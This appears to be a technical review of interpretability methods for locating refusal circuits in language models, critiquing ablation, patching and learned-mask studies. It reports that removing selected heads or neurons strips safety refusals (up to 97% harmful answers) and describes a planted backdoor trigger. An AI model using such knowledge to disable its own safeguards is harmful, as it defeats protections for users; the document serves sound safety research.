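| Refusal continues | Refusal starts | A can trigger refusal, but the model can refuse without it |
| Refusal continues | No refusal | Changing A alone does not affect whether the model refuses |

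Even in the last row, A may be relevant. Suppose a model refuses if A and B are both active, or if a third component C is. When a researcher ablates A, the model still refuses because of C. When the researcher patches A into a harmless prompt, the model does not refuse because B is inactive. Both tests miss A, although it is part of one of the two routes to refusal.

### Measuring removal and insertion

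Causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the routes it takes, has a name for each measurement. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is how much the output falls when a component takes its value from the other prompt. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is how much the other prompt's output rises when it receives the component's original value. *Slaying the Hydra* writes them as

$$\text{NIE}_M = Y(a, M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) \qquad\qquad \text{PIE}_M = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a', M(a'))$$

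For refusal, $a$ is the harmful prompt, $a'$ the harmless one, $M$ the component and $Y$ the refusal margin. In the either-one model, A has an NIE of 3 − 3 = 0 and a PIE of 3 − (−2) = 5. In the both-needed model, its NIE is 5 and its PIE is 0. In the car example, head A has an NIE and a PIE of 4.

These names are easy to confuse because Judea Pearl, whose 2001 definition most papers cite, used "natural indirect effect" for what the formulas above call the pure indirect effect. A developer should therefore state which prompt the model was running on and which prompt the patch came from.

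In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two measures, NIE minus PIE, the interaction, because it measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of everything else. For A, the interaction is −5 in the either-one model and +5 in the both-needed model. They prove that its size depends on how much the component's activation changes between the prompts, how much the activity that bypasses the component changes, and how curved the rest of the network is.

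Similar prompts therefore tend to give similar results in both directions. On subject–verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by NIE and by PIE gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.996). On the "John and Mary" task with new names in the second prompt, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. None of these tasks involved refusal. A pair such as "steal" and "clean" also differs by one word, but that word switches the model from refusing to complying, so the activations may change a lot and it would be unwise to assume that the two directions agree.

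### Kill and faithfulness for whole circuits

The same distinction applies to a set of components. *Slaying the Hydra* pairs faithfulness with "kill", which ablates the circuit and keeps everything else:

$$\text{Kill}(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M \setminus C)$ is the score with only the circuit ablated, and the other terms are the same as in the faithfulness formula. A kill of 1 means ablating the circuit lowers the score as much as ablating every candidate component. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1 and a kill of 0 in the either-one model, but a faithfulness of 0 and a kill of 1 in the both-needed model.

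Kill can also exceed 1. When *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* retested the hand-traced "John and Mary" circuit, ablating its 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, giving a kill of 1.29. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the preference by 1.44, giving a faithfulness of 0.61. These other heads help the model choose the right name when the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong one when the circuit is ablated. If a refusal circuit had a kill well above 1, an auditor should suspect that the remaining components push towards compliance.

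Barez and colleagues recommend a simpler necessity score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ablated model's performance to the full model's. For the refusal circuit in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, the score is 1 − 20.3/93.8, or 0.78. This works for refusal rates but not for margins, which can be negative. In the car example, patching head A lowers the margin from +3 to −1, so the score would be 1 + 1/3, or 1.33.

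### Three tests called sufficiency

A developer who calls a circuit sufficient may have run any of three quite different tests.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a resulting refusal shows |
|---|---|---|
| Running alone | Keeps the circuit on a harmful prompt and ablates the rest | The circuit can produce refusal without the rest responding to the request |
| Insertion | Copies the circuit's activations from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one | The circuit's signal can trigger refusal when the rest of the model is free to respond |
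| Editing | Zeroes, scales or adds to something inside the model | The change can set off refusal, by whatever route |

Suppose component A detects harm and a later component, D, reads A's output and writes the refusal. If a researcher inserts A's activation from a harmful prompt into a run on a harmless one, D responds and the model refuses. If the researcher runs A alone, with D held at its harmless value, the model complies. A is therefore sufficient by the insertion test but not when it runs alone. An edit can pass the editing test just by removing something that suppressed refusal, as happened when Eswar and colleagues zeroed weight rows.

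Barez and colleagues define sufficiency by the first test in their chapter on circuits, but by the second in their mathematical appendix.

The sufficiency test, which runs the circuit alone, also has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the researcher fills the rest of the model with activations from a harmless prompt, so the circuit still has a working model around it. In the strong version, used by Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, everything outside the circuit is set to zero. They note that circuits found in the usual way typically fail this test. Passing it therefore supports a stronger claim of sufficiency, although it may require much of the circuit that has nothing to do with refusal.

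### Why backups outrank the heads they replace

GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "John and Mary" task contains the best-studied backup components. Three primary heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output, and eight more heads can take over from them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated all three primaries, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, which lowered the preference by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups' response to the loss was sustaining the behaviour.

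Ranking components by the effect of removing them wrongly places the backups in such a circuit above the primaries. In *Slaying the Hydra*, removing the backups as a group had an effect of 0.74, while removing the primaries had an effect of 0.14. The primaries look unimportant because the backups take over when the primaries are removed. The paper compares this to a standard puzzle in the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she had not thrown.

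The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then ask what Suzy's throw did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do the same with the model. They choose some components downstream of the ablated set, which they call witnesses, and pin them to the values they had before the ablation:

$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, so the method averages over many random choices of witnesses. With this averaging, the effect of removing the primaries rises to 1.16 and the effect of removing the backups falls to 0.60.

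A developer who tests heads in only one direction can miss important ones. The top head by insertion is a name mover with a PIE of 2.58, but it ranks only twelfth by removal, with an NIE of 0.29. Nine heads that help the model notice a repeated name all rank in the top 26 by removal, but eight of them fall outside the top 26 by insertion because they have little effect unless other heads are also active. A shortlist of refusal heads based on only one direction could leave out an entire group in the same way.

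### Do backups switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that compensation is already present in the intact model, whereas researchers often describe backups as dormant until something fails. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it, and measured what later parts of the model contributed.

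If a component waited for a failure, its contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise. Most contributions instead followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is +1 when the neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has its value on the opposite statement, and 0 halfway between. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how component $r$ responds to the dose. Of 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components "counterweights" because they shift against the signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of ten heads also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

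Under this account, deleting a component also removes the signal that its counterweights were opposing, which looks as if backups have taken over. The evidence for gradual compensation is strong on this task, but it does not rule out true backups elsewhere. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found both patterns among GPT-2's eight backups. Three had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they were working in parallel all along. Another had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 once the name movers were removed. One went from harming performance on the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

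A counterweight leaves traces in the intact model that an auditor can look for, but a fully dormant backup may leave none. Gong and colleagues prove that a score computed from one component at a time in the intact model cannot always find backups. For example, two components might both output nothing until the primary fails, when only one of them takes over. Before the failure, they have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any such score must be the same for both.

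Their remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary set $S$:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S - \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

A high score means that $u$ became more important when $S$ was removed. On GPT-2's known backups, this score had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. The AUROC fell to 0.40 with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on removing the right heads. The method takes about twice as many runs as ablating each head once.

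The method is less convincing outside this textbook circuit. The score agreed with the measured amount of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. An auditor could use the method to identify suspected backups, but would then have to ablate them together with the circuit. If refusals continue when only the circuit is ablated but stop when the backups are ablated too, the developer's list was incomplete.

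### Searching for sets, and damage to other tasks

Testing every combination of heads would catch all such interactions, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra head. *Slaying the Hydra* presents JuntaLearner, a search method that learns which combinations are worth testing. Each head has a score that sets its chance of selection. At each step, the method draws several sets of heads, patches each set on the same prompt pairs, measures how much of the behaviour disappears, and raises the scores of the heads that contributed. The sets shrink during training, from 142 heads to 71, 43, 21 and 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets can include a primary head together with its backups, while small sets help separate the heads that matter from the rest.

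A search that rewards damage may simply find components that the model needs for everything. In GPT-2, patching the first layer's MLP alone destroys every task that the paper tested, so that MLP would have a high kill for any of them. The paper therefore adds a measure called "net", which subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

$$\text{Net}(C) = \min\{1, \text{Kill}(C)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \text{Kill}_j(C)\}$$

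$T$ is the set of other tasks. Suppose a refusal circuit has a kill of 0.9 on refusal and 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks. The negative value counts as 0, so that improvement on one task doesn't offset damage to another, and the net is 0.9 − 0.4/4 = 0.8. Averaging can still obscure a serious loss on a single task. For example, if the circuit had a kill of 0.8 on arithmetic and 0 on the other three tasks, the net would still be 0.7. An auditor should therefore ask for the kill on each task.

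Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with other ways of ranking attention heads on up to five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives average scores, weighted towards small circuits. For EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, it shows the versions that rank heads by signed score, which did better than those that rank by absolute value.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net on any task |
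|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods on kill, but with one setting per model it is only about as good as patching each head exactly. The tuned version uses the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task and measure, which overstates its performance. Its practical advantage is speed on large models. On Llama-3.1-8B it took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching, but it was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

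Pinning witnesses also contributed less than the GPT-2 example suggests. Pinning all eligible witnesses lowered the net, kill and faithfulness scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3 it improved net but lowered the other two. None of the default settings use it. The gains seem to come mainly from testing heads in sets. The experiments covered only attention heads and did not include refusal.

On Qwen3, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net was negative on three because it selected the same heads whatever the task. A large drop in refusals after ablation could likewise come from removing heads that the method selects for every task. Matryoshka Attribution searches for components to keep, whereas JuntaLearner searches for components to remove. Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's default on faithfulness in 8 of 15 combinations of model and task,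 but lost to it on kill in 12. The search objective influences which test a circuit passes, so an auditor should give more weight to the test that the developer did not optimise for.

### Many sufficient circuits in one model

The either-one model has two circuits, A alone and B alone. Each is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Larger models can have many more such circuits. Suppose a model has ten heads that are all active on harmful prompts, and it refuses if at least four of them are active. Any four of these heads form a sufficient circuit, which gives 210 circuits. Ablating any one of them leaves six active heads, so the model still refuses.

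If the model requires six active heads instead, there are again 210 circuits, each with six heads. Any of them can produce refusal alone, and ablating any of them stops refusal because only four active heads remain. Each of 210 developers could find a different circuit, run both tests properly and correctly report that it was necessary and sufficient. It would still be wrong to call any of these circuits "the refusal circuit".

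Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on the "John and Mary" task, using a search that penalises connections it has already chosen. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Removing either one reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing, so each passed both tests. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

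A search for a small indispensable core found three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy by themselves. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. Someone who ablated the connections one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model must contain different circuits that give the same answer. If the connections' contributions approximately add up, each circuit's output is close to the sum of its connections' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with the size of the network that many different ones must have nearly equal sums. If the model's decision has some margin, those small differences do not change its answer. The theorem does not establish how many such circuits a particular refusal behaviour has.

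How much the circuits can differ also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when they only had to get the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. A developer can therefore find a more distinctive circuit by requiring it to match more than the refusal decision. Chen and colleagues also argue that their circuits are all active in normal operation and are not backups. That is harder to establish, because a search over some 32,000 connections may find a set that can do the task in isolation but that the intact model hardly uses.

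In very small networks, researchers can count every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 536 explanations in terms of simple logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. Many of the 85 circuits presumably contain one another, so they are not 85 unrelated mechanisms, but the explanations often differed on which logical steps the network took.

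As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because it left less spare capacity. A network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

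Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. They also ask whether uniqueness matters. If a developer uses a circuit only to predict when the model will refuse, any circuit that predicts well is good enough. But a developer might claim that an attacker must disable these particular heads to stop refusals, and that claim could be false if another circuit exists.

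### Does holding components fixed create impossible states?

One objection to these tests is that they put the model into states it never enters by itself. When a researcher removes the name movers and pins the backups, the backups behave as though the name movers were still working. No prompt produces that combination, so the model's response to it may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate otherwise dormant pathways and so suggest a mechanism the model does not use. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour.

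The objection applies to ordinary ablation too. The dose scale shows how far each type of ablation moves a component. Head A in the car example has a value of 5 on "steal" and 1 on "clean", with a midpoint of 3:

| What replaces head A's output on "steal" | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal run) | 5 | +1 |
| Average of the two prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Value from "clean" | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 |

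Zero ablation moves the head further than switching to the harmless prompt does. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses followed a straight line between −1 and +1 but levelled off beyond −1, so results from outside that range may not describe what happens within it. Patching from a matched prompt at least gives each component a value that occurs naturally, even if the combination does not.

Pinning measures something different from ordinary removal. If someone deleted GPT-2's name movers, the backups would respond and the loss would be 0.14, so that figure better shows how well a behaviour would survive damage. The 1.16 figure, obtained with pinning, estimates how much the name movers contribute when nothing compensates for them, which is more relevant to how the intact model reaches its answer. A developer who pins components should report both figures and list what was pinned.

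An auditor can also check whether the unusual state itself causes the effect. One way is to repeat the test with the same witnesses pinned, but with random components from the same layers in place of the circuit. If the margin falls about as far, the effect probably has little to do with the circuit. The auditor can also move the circuit only halfway towards its harmless values. If the margin falls smoothly as the circuit moves further, the result is less likely to depend on one extreme state.

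## Refusal circuits tested on generated answers

The refusal margin measures the model's choice of first word, but users see the whole answer. Four studies from 2026 altered refusal circuits and then had the models write answers. Two of them, one by Frank and one by Liu and colleagues, chose components by scoring them. The other two, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used training to learn which components to select.

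| Study | Models | Change made before generating answers | Judge of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Zeroed 50 MLP neurons | Not stated |
| Frank | Mainly Phi-4-mini | Ablated 1–26 attention heads | Automatic rules, then people |
| *SafeSeek* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Removed or isolated a learned set of heads and neurons | Llama Guard, a safety classifier |
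| *SafeEvo* | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Removed or isolated a learned set of MLP neurons | Refusal phrases and Llama Guard |

### A lower margin and differently worded refusals

Liu and colleagues ran each of 16 harmful prompts through Qwen3-4B twice, once as written and once with the key word misspelled. They scored each neuron by

$$I_n = c_n\,(\tilde{a}_n - a_n)$$

Here $c_n$ is how much one unit of the neuron's activation moves the margin, and the bracketed term is how much the misspelling changed that activation. Like direct logit attribution, the score excludes any influence that passes through later components. Most of the 50 highest-scoring neurons, out of the model's 350,208, are in the last fifth of the network.

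Zeroing these neurons lowered the refusal margin by 64% on the 16 prompts and by 57% on 200 new ones. Zeroing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%, so the effect on the margin is specific to the chosen neurons.

However, the margin was a poor guide to the answers. On a larger set of harmful prompts, 296 of 520 answers dropped the standard opening ("I'm unable to assist with that request") and went straight to warning that the act was illegal or unethical. The average margin stays positive after a 64% drop, so the model should mostly have kept refusing in its usual words. The margin compares only refusal openers with compliance openers, so it does not measure answers that start with neither, such as these, which begin with words like "Hacking" or "Creating".

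Of the remaining answers, 96 became unclear and three counted as harmful compliance, a rate of 0.6% across all 520 answers. But some of the unclear answers began an article or story on the requested subject before changing course. Counting all 96 as harmful would raise the rate to 19%.

The labels also seem to miss some refusals. One published example of "compliance" states that writing the requested software is illegal and unethical. In seven answers about suicide, the ablation changed "I am unable to" to "I cannot", and the label changed from "unclear" to "refusal". Liu and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more decisive, but most readers would call both versions refusals.

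Another test in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the low compliance rate. On the 16 discovery prompts, ablating the top 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into "compliance". At a rate of three compliant answers in 520, the chance of seeing even one among 14 is about 8%. This test probably counts any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, but the paper doesn't say so. A developer could truthfully quote either figure, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the answers themselves.

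Liu and colleagues also copied the 50 neurons' activations from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless ones, and the model refused all six. This suggests that inserting these activations is enough to cause refusal, but the test was small and did not compare them with activations from random neurons.

They also did not generate answers with random neurons ablated, arguing that a change of under 1% in the margin was very unlikely to change an answer. That is plausible, but their results show that answers can change in ways the margin does not reflect, and generating a few hundred more answers would have settled the question.

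The findings also vary between models. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating the selected neurons had no effect on the margin. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons stopped 5 of 12 refusals. Ablating 1,000 stopped all 12, but about half of the resulting answers were degraded text. The results therefore support the fairly narrow claim that in Qwen3-4B these 50 neurons are necessary for the usual wording of a refusal and their activations can trigger a refusal.

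### Internal effects that barely change the answers

Direct attribution missed the layer-17 head in Frank's study of Qwen3-8B, ranking it 149th on the original 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on the later set of 120, both too low for a shortlist. Frank found it by swapping outputs between matched prompts, a method the paper calls interchange.

The outcome measure was not the refusal margin. The model first wrote a short answer to the control question, and Frank then calculated how unlikely those same words would be after the sensitive question. If $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token, the two effects of a head are

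$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(\text{sensitive}) - \ell(\text{sensitive, head from control})}{\ell(\text{sensitive}) - \ell(\text{control})}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(\text{control, head from sensitive}) - \ell(\text{control})}{\ell(\text{sensitive}) - \ell(\text{control})}$$

Frank averaged the numerator and the denominator over all pairs before dividing.

| Model | Head | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing it |
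|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 10,000 random sign flips of the data produced a joint effect as large. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, removing this head suppressed later heads by 10.5% on average, while removing each of ten random heads at similar depths suppressed them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

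The Qwen result is less clearly about refusal. One pair matches a question about Tiananmen Square with one about the Berlin Wall. An answer about Berlin is unlikely after a question about Tiananmen whether or not the model refuses, so part of the measured gap reflects the change of subject. Qwen also refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive prompts, according to automatic labels. In a separate run, an automatic rule again labelled nine responses as refusals, while two human readers counted 22 and 44. The head evidently affects how Qwen handles politically sensitive questions, but Qwen did not refuse most of them.

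The tests on generated answers gave Phi-4-mini harmful requests. After a first screen with automatic labels, Frank had people read 198 answers, 33 from each condition. Two readers who did not know which heads were missing agreed on 194 of the answers, and a third reader settled the other four.

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals, automatic labels | Refusals, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 | 33 of 33 |
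| The layer-13 head alone | 30 of 30 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | – | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | – | 8 of 33 |
| 26 heads across several layers | 18 of 30 | 14 of 33 |

The head with the strongest internal effect barely affected whether Phi refused, but ablating ten heads together removed most refusals. Ablating 26 heads removed fewer, perhaps because the larger group included some that suppress refusal. In Gemma-2-2B, internal tests had found a similar chain of heads, but ablating all the selected groups at once only lowered refusals from 30 to 29 out of 30.

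This is good evidence that refusal in Phi depends on heads in several layers. Its main weakness is that it lacks a comparison with ten randomly chosen heads. The human labels also record only whether an answer was a refusal, so a non-refusal could be harmful, evasive or garbled.

An internal score might still be useful if it predicted which answers would change. Frank tested this on 96 human-labelled answers, using a score for how strongly the residual stream pointed in the "sensitive" direction. Across all interventions, the change in this score had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. Among answers produced under the same intervention, the correlation was −0.09. The score therefore helped somewhat in identifying which interventions reduced refusals, but not which prompts they affected. The second correlation is uncertain because three of the five interventions produced nearly uniform results.

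Inserting the layer-13 head's activation affected answers much more than removing the head. Phi refused none of 120 harmful requests written in a simple cipher, mostly treating them as puzzles. When Frank inserted the head's activation from the plain version of each request, 58 answers were automatically labelled as refusals. In these tests, the head could trigger refusal in Phi, but the model could also refuse without it. The same experiment in Qwen produced no refusals, even with activations from ten heads inserted.

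### Training a mask to select the circuit

The two studies led by Miao Yu do not rank components. They attach a switch to each one and train all the switches together while the model's weights stay fixed. Component $u$ has a trainable number $z_u$, which sets its mask:

$$\hat{m}_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sigmoid}(z_u) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model multiplies the component's output by this mask, so 1 keeps the output and 0 removes it. A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore use a straight-through estimator, which runs the model with the mask set to 0 or 1 but calculates gradients as if the mask were the smooth sigmoid value.

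*SafeEvo* trains the switches to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}}(C) + \beta\, L_{\text{comply}}(M \setminus C) + \lambda\, \text{size}(C)$$

The first part is low when the circuit $C$, running alone, gives a high probability to prewritten refusals. The second is low when the rest of the model gives a high probability to prewritten harmful answers. The third penalises large circuits. *SafeSeek* trains two sets of switches, one for a small circuit that should refuse and one for a large remainder that should comply, and penalises components that appear in both.

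Unlike a ranking, this approach evaluates components together, so it can remove a head along with its backups. It also trains on whole answers instead of a first token. But the training optimises for the results of removing the circuit and running it alone, so good results on those tests are weaker evidence than they would be for a circuit found another way.

### The removed set and the isolated set

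*SafeSeek* reports some of the largest effects in the literature. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to prompts like those used in training and to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents.

| Version of the model | Heads in the set | Neurons in the set | Harmful answers, similar prompts | Harmful answers, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | – | 0.8% | 7.9% |
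| With a set removed | 3.03% | 0.79% | 96.9% | 81.5% |
| With only a set running | 0.32% | 1.38% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The removal result is strong evidence that refusals depend on the removed components. After the removal, the model gave harmful answers 97% of the time, which a broken model would be unlikely to do, and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 69.7% to 64.2%. Yu and colleagues don't report removing random components for comparison, so whether the effect is specific to these components remains untested.

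The isolation result is much weaker, because Llama Guard would also give a score of 0% to a model that produced only blank or garbled text. Yu and colleagues describe this problem in another experiment, where a version of the method failed to train properly. The unwanted behaviour disappeared, but the model's maths score also fell to 0%, and they rightly call the low rate of unwanted behaviour an artefact of the model's collapse. For the isolated refusal circuit, they report neither a count of refusals nor any check that the output was coherent.

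The two results also concern different sets of heads and neurons, although the paper calls both the safety circuit. The removed set has more than nine times as many heads as the isolated one and just over half as many neurons. The Jaccard overlap would be highest if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger, which gives a maximum of 0.32/3.03, or 0.11, for heads and 0.79/1.38, or 0.57, for neurons. The paper does not report the actual overlap, which could be far lower.

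The paper's experiments on backdoors give reason to expect a low overlap. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In one experiment, a trigger phrase made Llama refuse ordinary requests. Removing 0.42% of the neurons eliminated the backdoor, and a circuit with about 1.7% of the neurons reproduced it alone. The paper reports that 1.70% of the neurons belong to both this circuit and the cleaned model, so nearly all of the circuit remained in the model after the researchers eliminated the backdoor.

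That small share is about as large as it could be, since it can never exceed the size of the circuit, yet Yu and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. If the refusal sets also overlap little, one set is necessary for refusal and an almost entirely different one can produce it. Running the removed set alone and removing the isolated set from the intact model would show whether one set is both necessary and sufficient.

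### A circuit that refuses more often than its model

*SafeEvo* looks for refusal circuits in models that have had no safety training, or little of it. Such models still refuse some harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, circuit alone | Refusals, circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

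Yu and colleagues call these circuits "functionally complete", but they are not faithful to their models. A faithful circuit for Llama-3-8B would refuse the same prompts as the model, about 48% of them. The isolated circuits refuse every prompt, so they match their models' decisions on only 48%, 35% and 16% of prompts. A circuit that never refused would match more often in all three cases.

A circuit that began every answer with a refusal, even when the prompt was harmless, would also produce the 100% figure. Neither *SafeEvo* nor *SafeSeek* reports running an isolated refusal circuit on harmless prompts. *SafeEvo* does use 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, but only on complete models, before and after further training. The check would be easy to add, since *SafeSeek* reports a similar one for its isolated backdoor circuit, which almost never produced the backdoor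 behaviour on inputs without the trigger.

"Alone" also needs some qualification, because the *SafeEvo* masks apply only to MLP neurons and every attention head keeps running. The selected neurons make up less than 1% of the candidates, but the network that produces the refusals is much larger than this set of neurons.

The table reports a rate of 48.04%, which is not possible with the 50 prompts described in the appendix, because every rate would be a multiple of 2%. An auditor should ask for the underlying counts. The Mistral model had been instruction-tuned, so only the other two models can support the paper's claim that refusal circuits exist after pretraining alone.

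### Can a mask create the behaviour it finds?

Choosing which parts of a network to switch off changes what it computes, much as changing its weights does. This can produce a misleading circuit, as the car example shows. In the original version, "everything else" lowered the margin by 3 on both prompts. Suppose "everything else" consists of neuron C, which always adds 4, and neuron D, which always subtracts 7.

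| | "steal" | "clean" |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +5 | +1 |
| Neuron B | +1 | 0 |
| Neuron C | +4 | +4 |
| Neuron D | −7 | −7 |
| **Full model** | **+3** | **−2** |
| **C alone** | **+4** | **+4** |
| **Everything except C** | **−1** | **−6** |

A mask that keeps only C meets all the criteria in the *SafeEvo* loss. With only C, the model refuses to help with stealing; without C, it complies; and the circuit is about as small as possible. However, C has the same value on both prompts, so it carries no information about harm. Because the mask switches off D, the remaining network refuses everything, which the full model does not do.

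Running C alone on "clean" reveals the problem, because it produces a refusal. Head A, which would also satisfy the loss, produces one too, but its margin drops from +5 to +1 between the two prompts while C's stays the same. An auditor should therefore ask for the isolated circuit's margins on both prompts in each pair, as well as its refusals.

A real search has far more freedom than this. *SafeEvo* trains the switches for all the MLP neurons on just 100 harmful prompts, and its loss doesn't reward the circuit for answering harmless ones. The resulting circuits are about the same size in all three models (0.74–0.80% of candidates) and refuse 100% of the time, although the intact models' refusal rates range from 16% to 48%. One would expect these results if the training were building something that refuses.

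This evidence isn't proof, because the intact model may contain a real refusal circuit that other components usually suppress. Isolating the circuit would then remove that suppression. Yu and colleagues favour a broadly similar explanation, in which models have weak refusal circuits before safety training and the training develops them.

Further controls could help decide between these explanations. The most informative is probably to train a mask of the same size towards a behaviour the model does not have, such as answering every harmful request with the same sentence about the weather. If that works equally well, a mask's success at producing refusals is only weak evidence about how the model refuses. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with randomly shuffled weights would be a stricter version of this test.

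A developer could also train the circuit to match the intact model's own answers to harmful and harmless prompts, rather than prewritten refusals. These would include the model's answers to harmful requests it doesn't refuse. On new prompts, a circuit that reflects the model's mechanism should then refuse roughly what the model refuses.

### What removing random neurons does

*SafeEvo* compares removing its circuits with removing the same number of random neurons from each weight matrix. The tests used 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

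| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, circuit removed | Refusals, random neurons removed | Harmful answers, intact / circuit removed / random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% / 91% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.6% | 23% | 33% / 89% / 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 0.6% | 42% | 42% / 88% / 35% |

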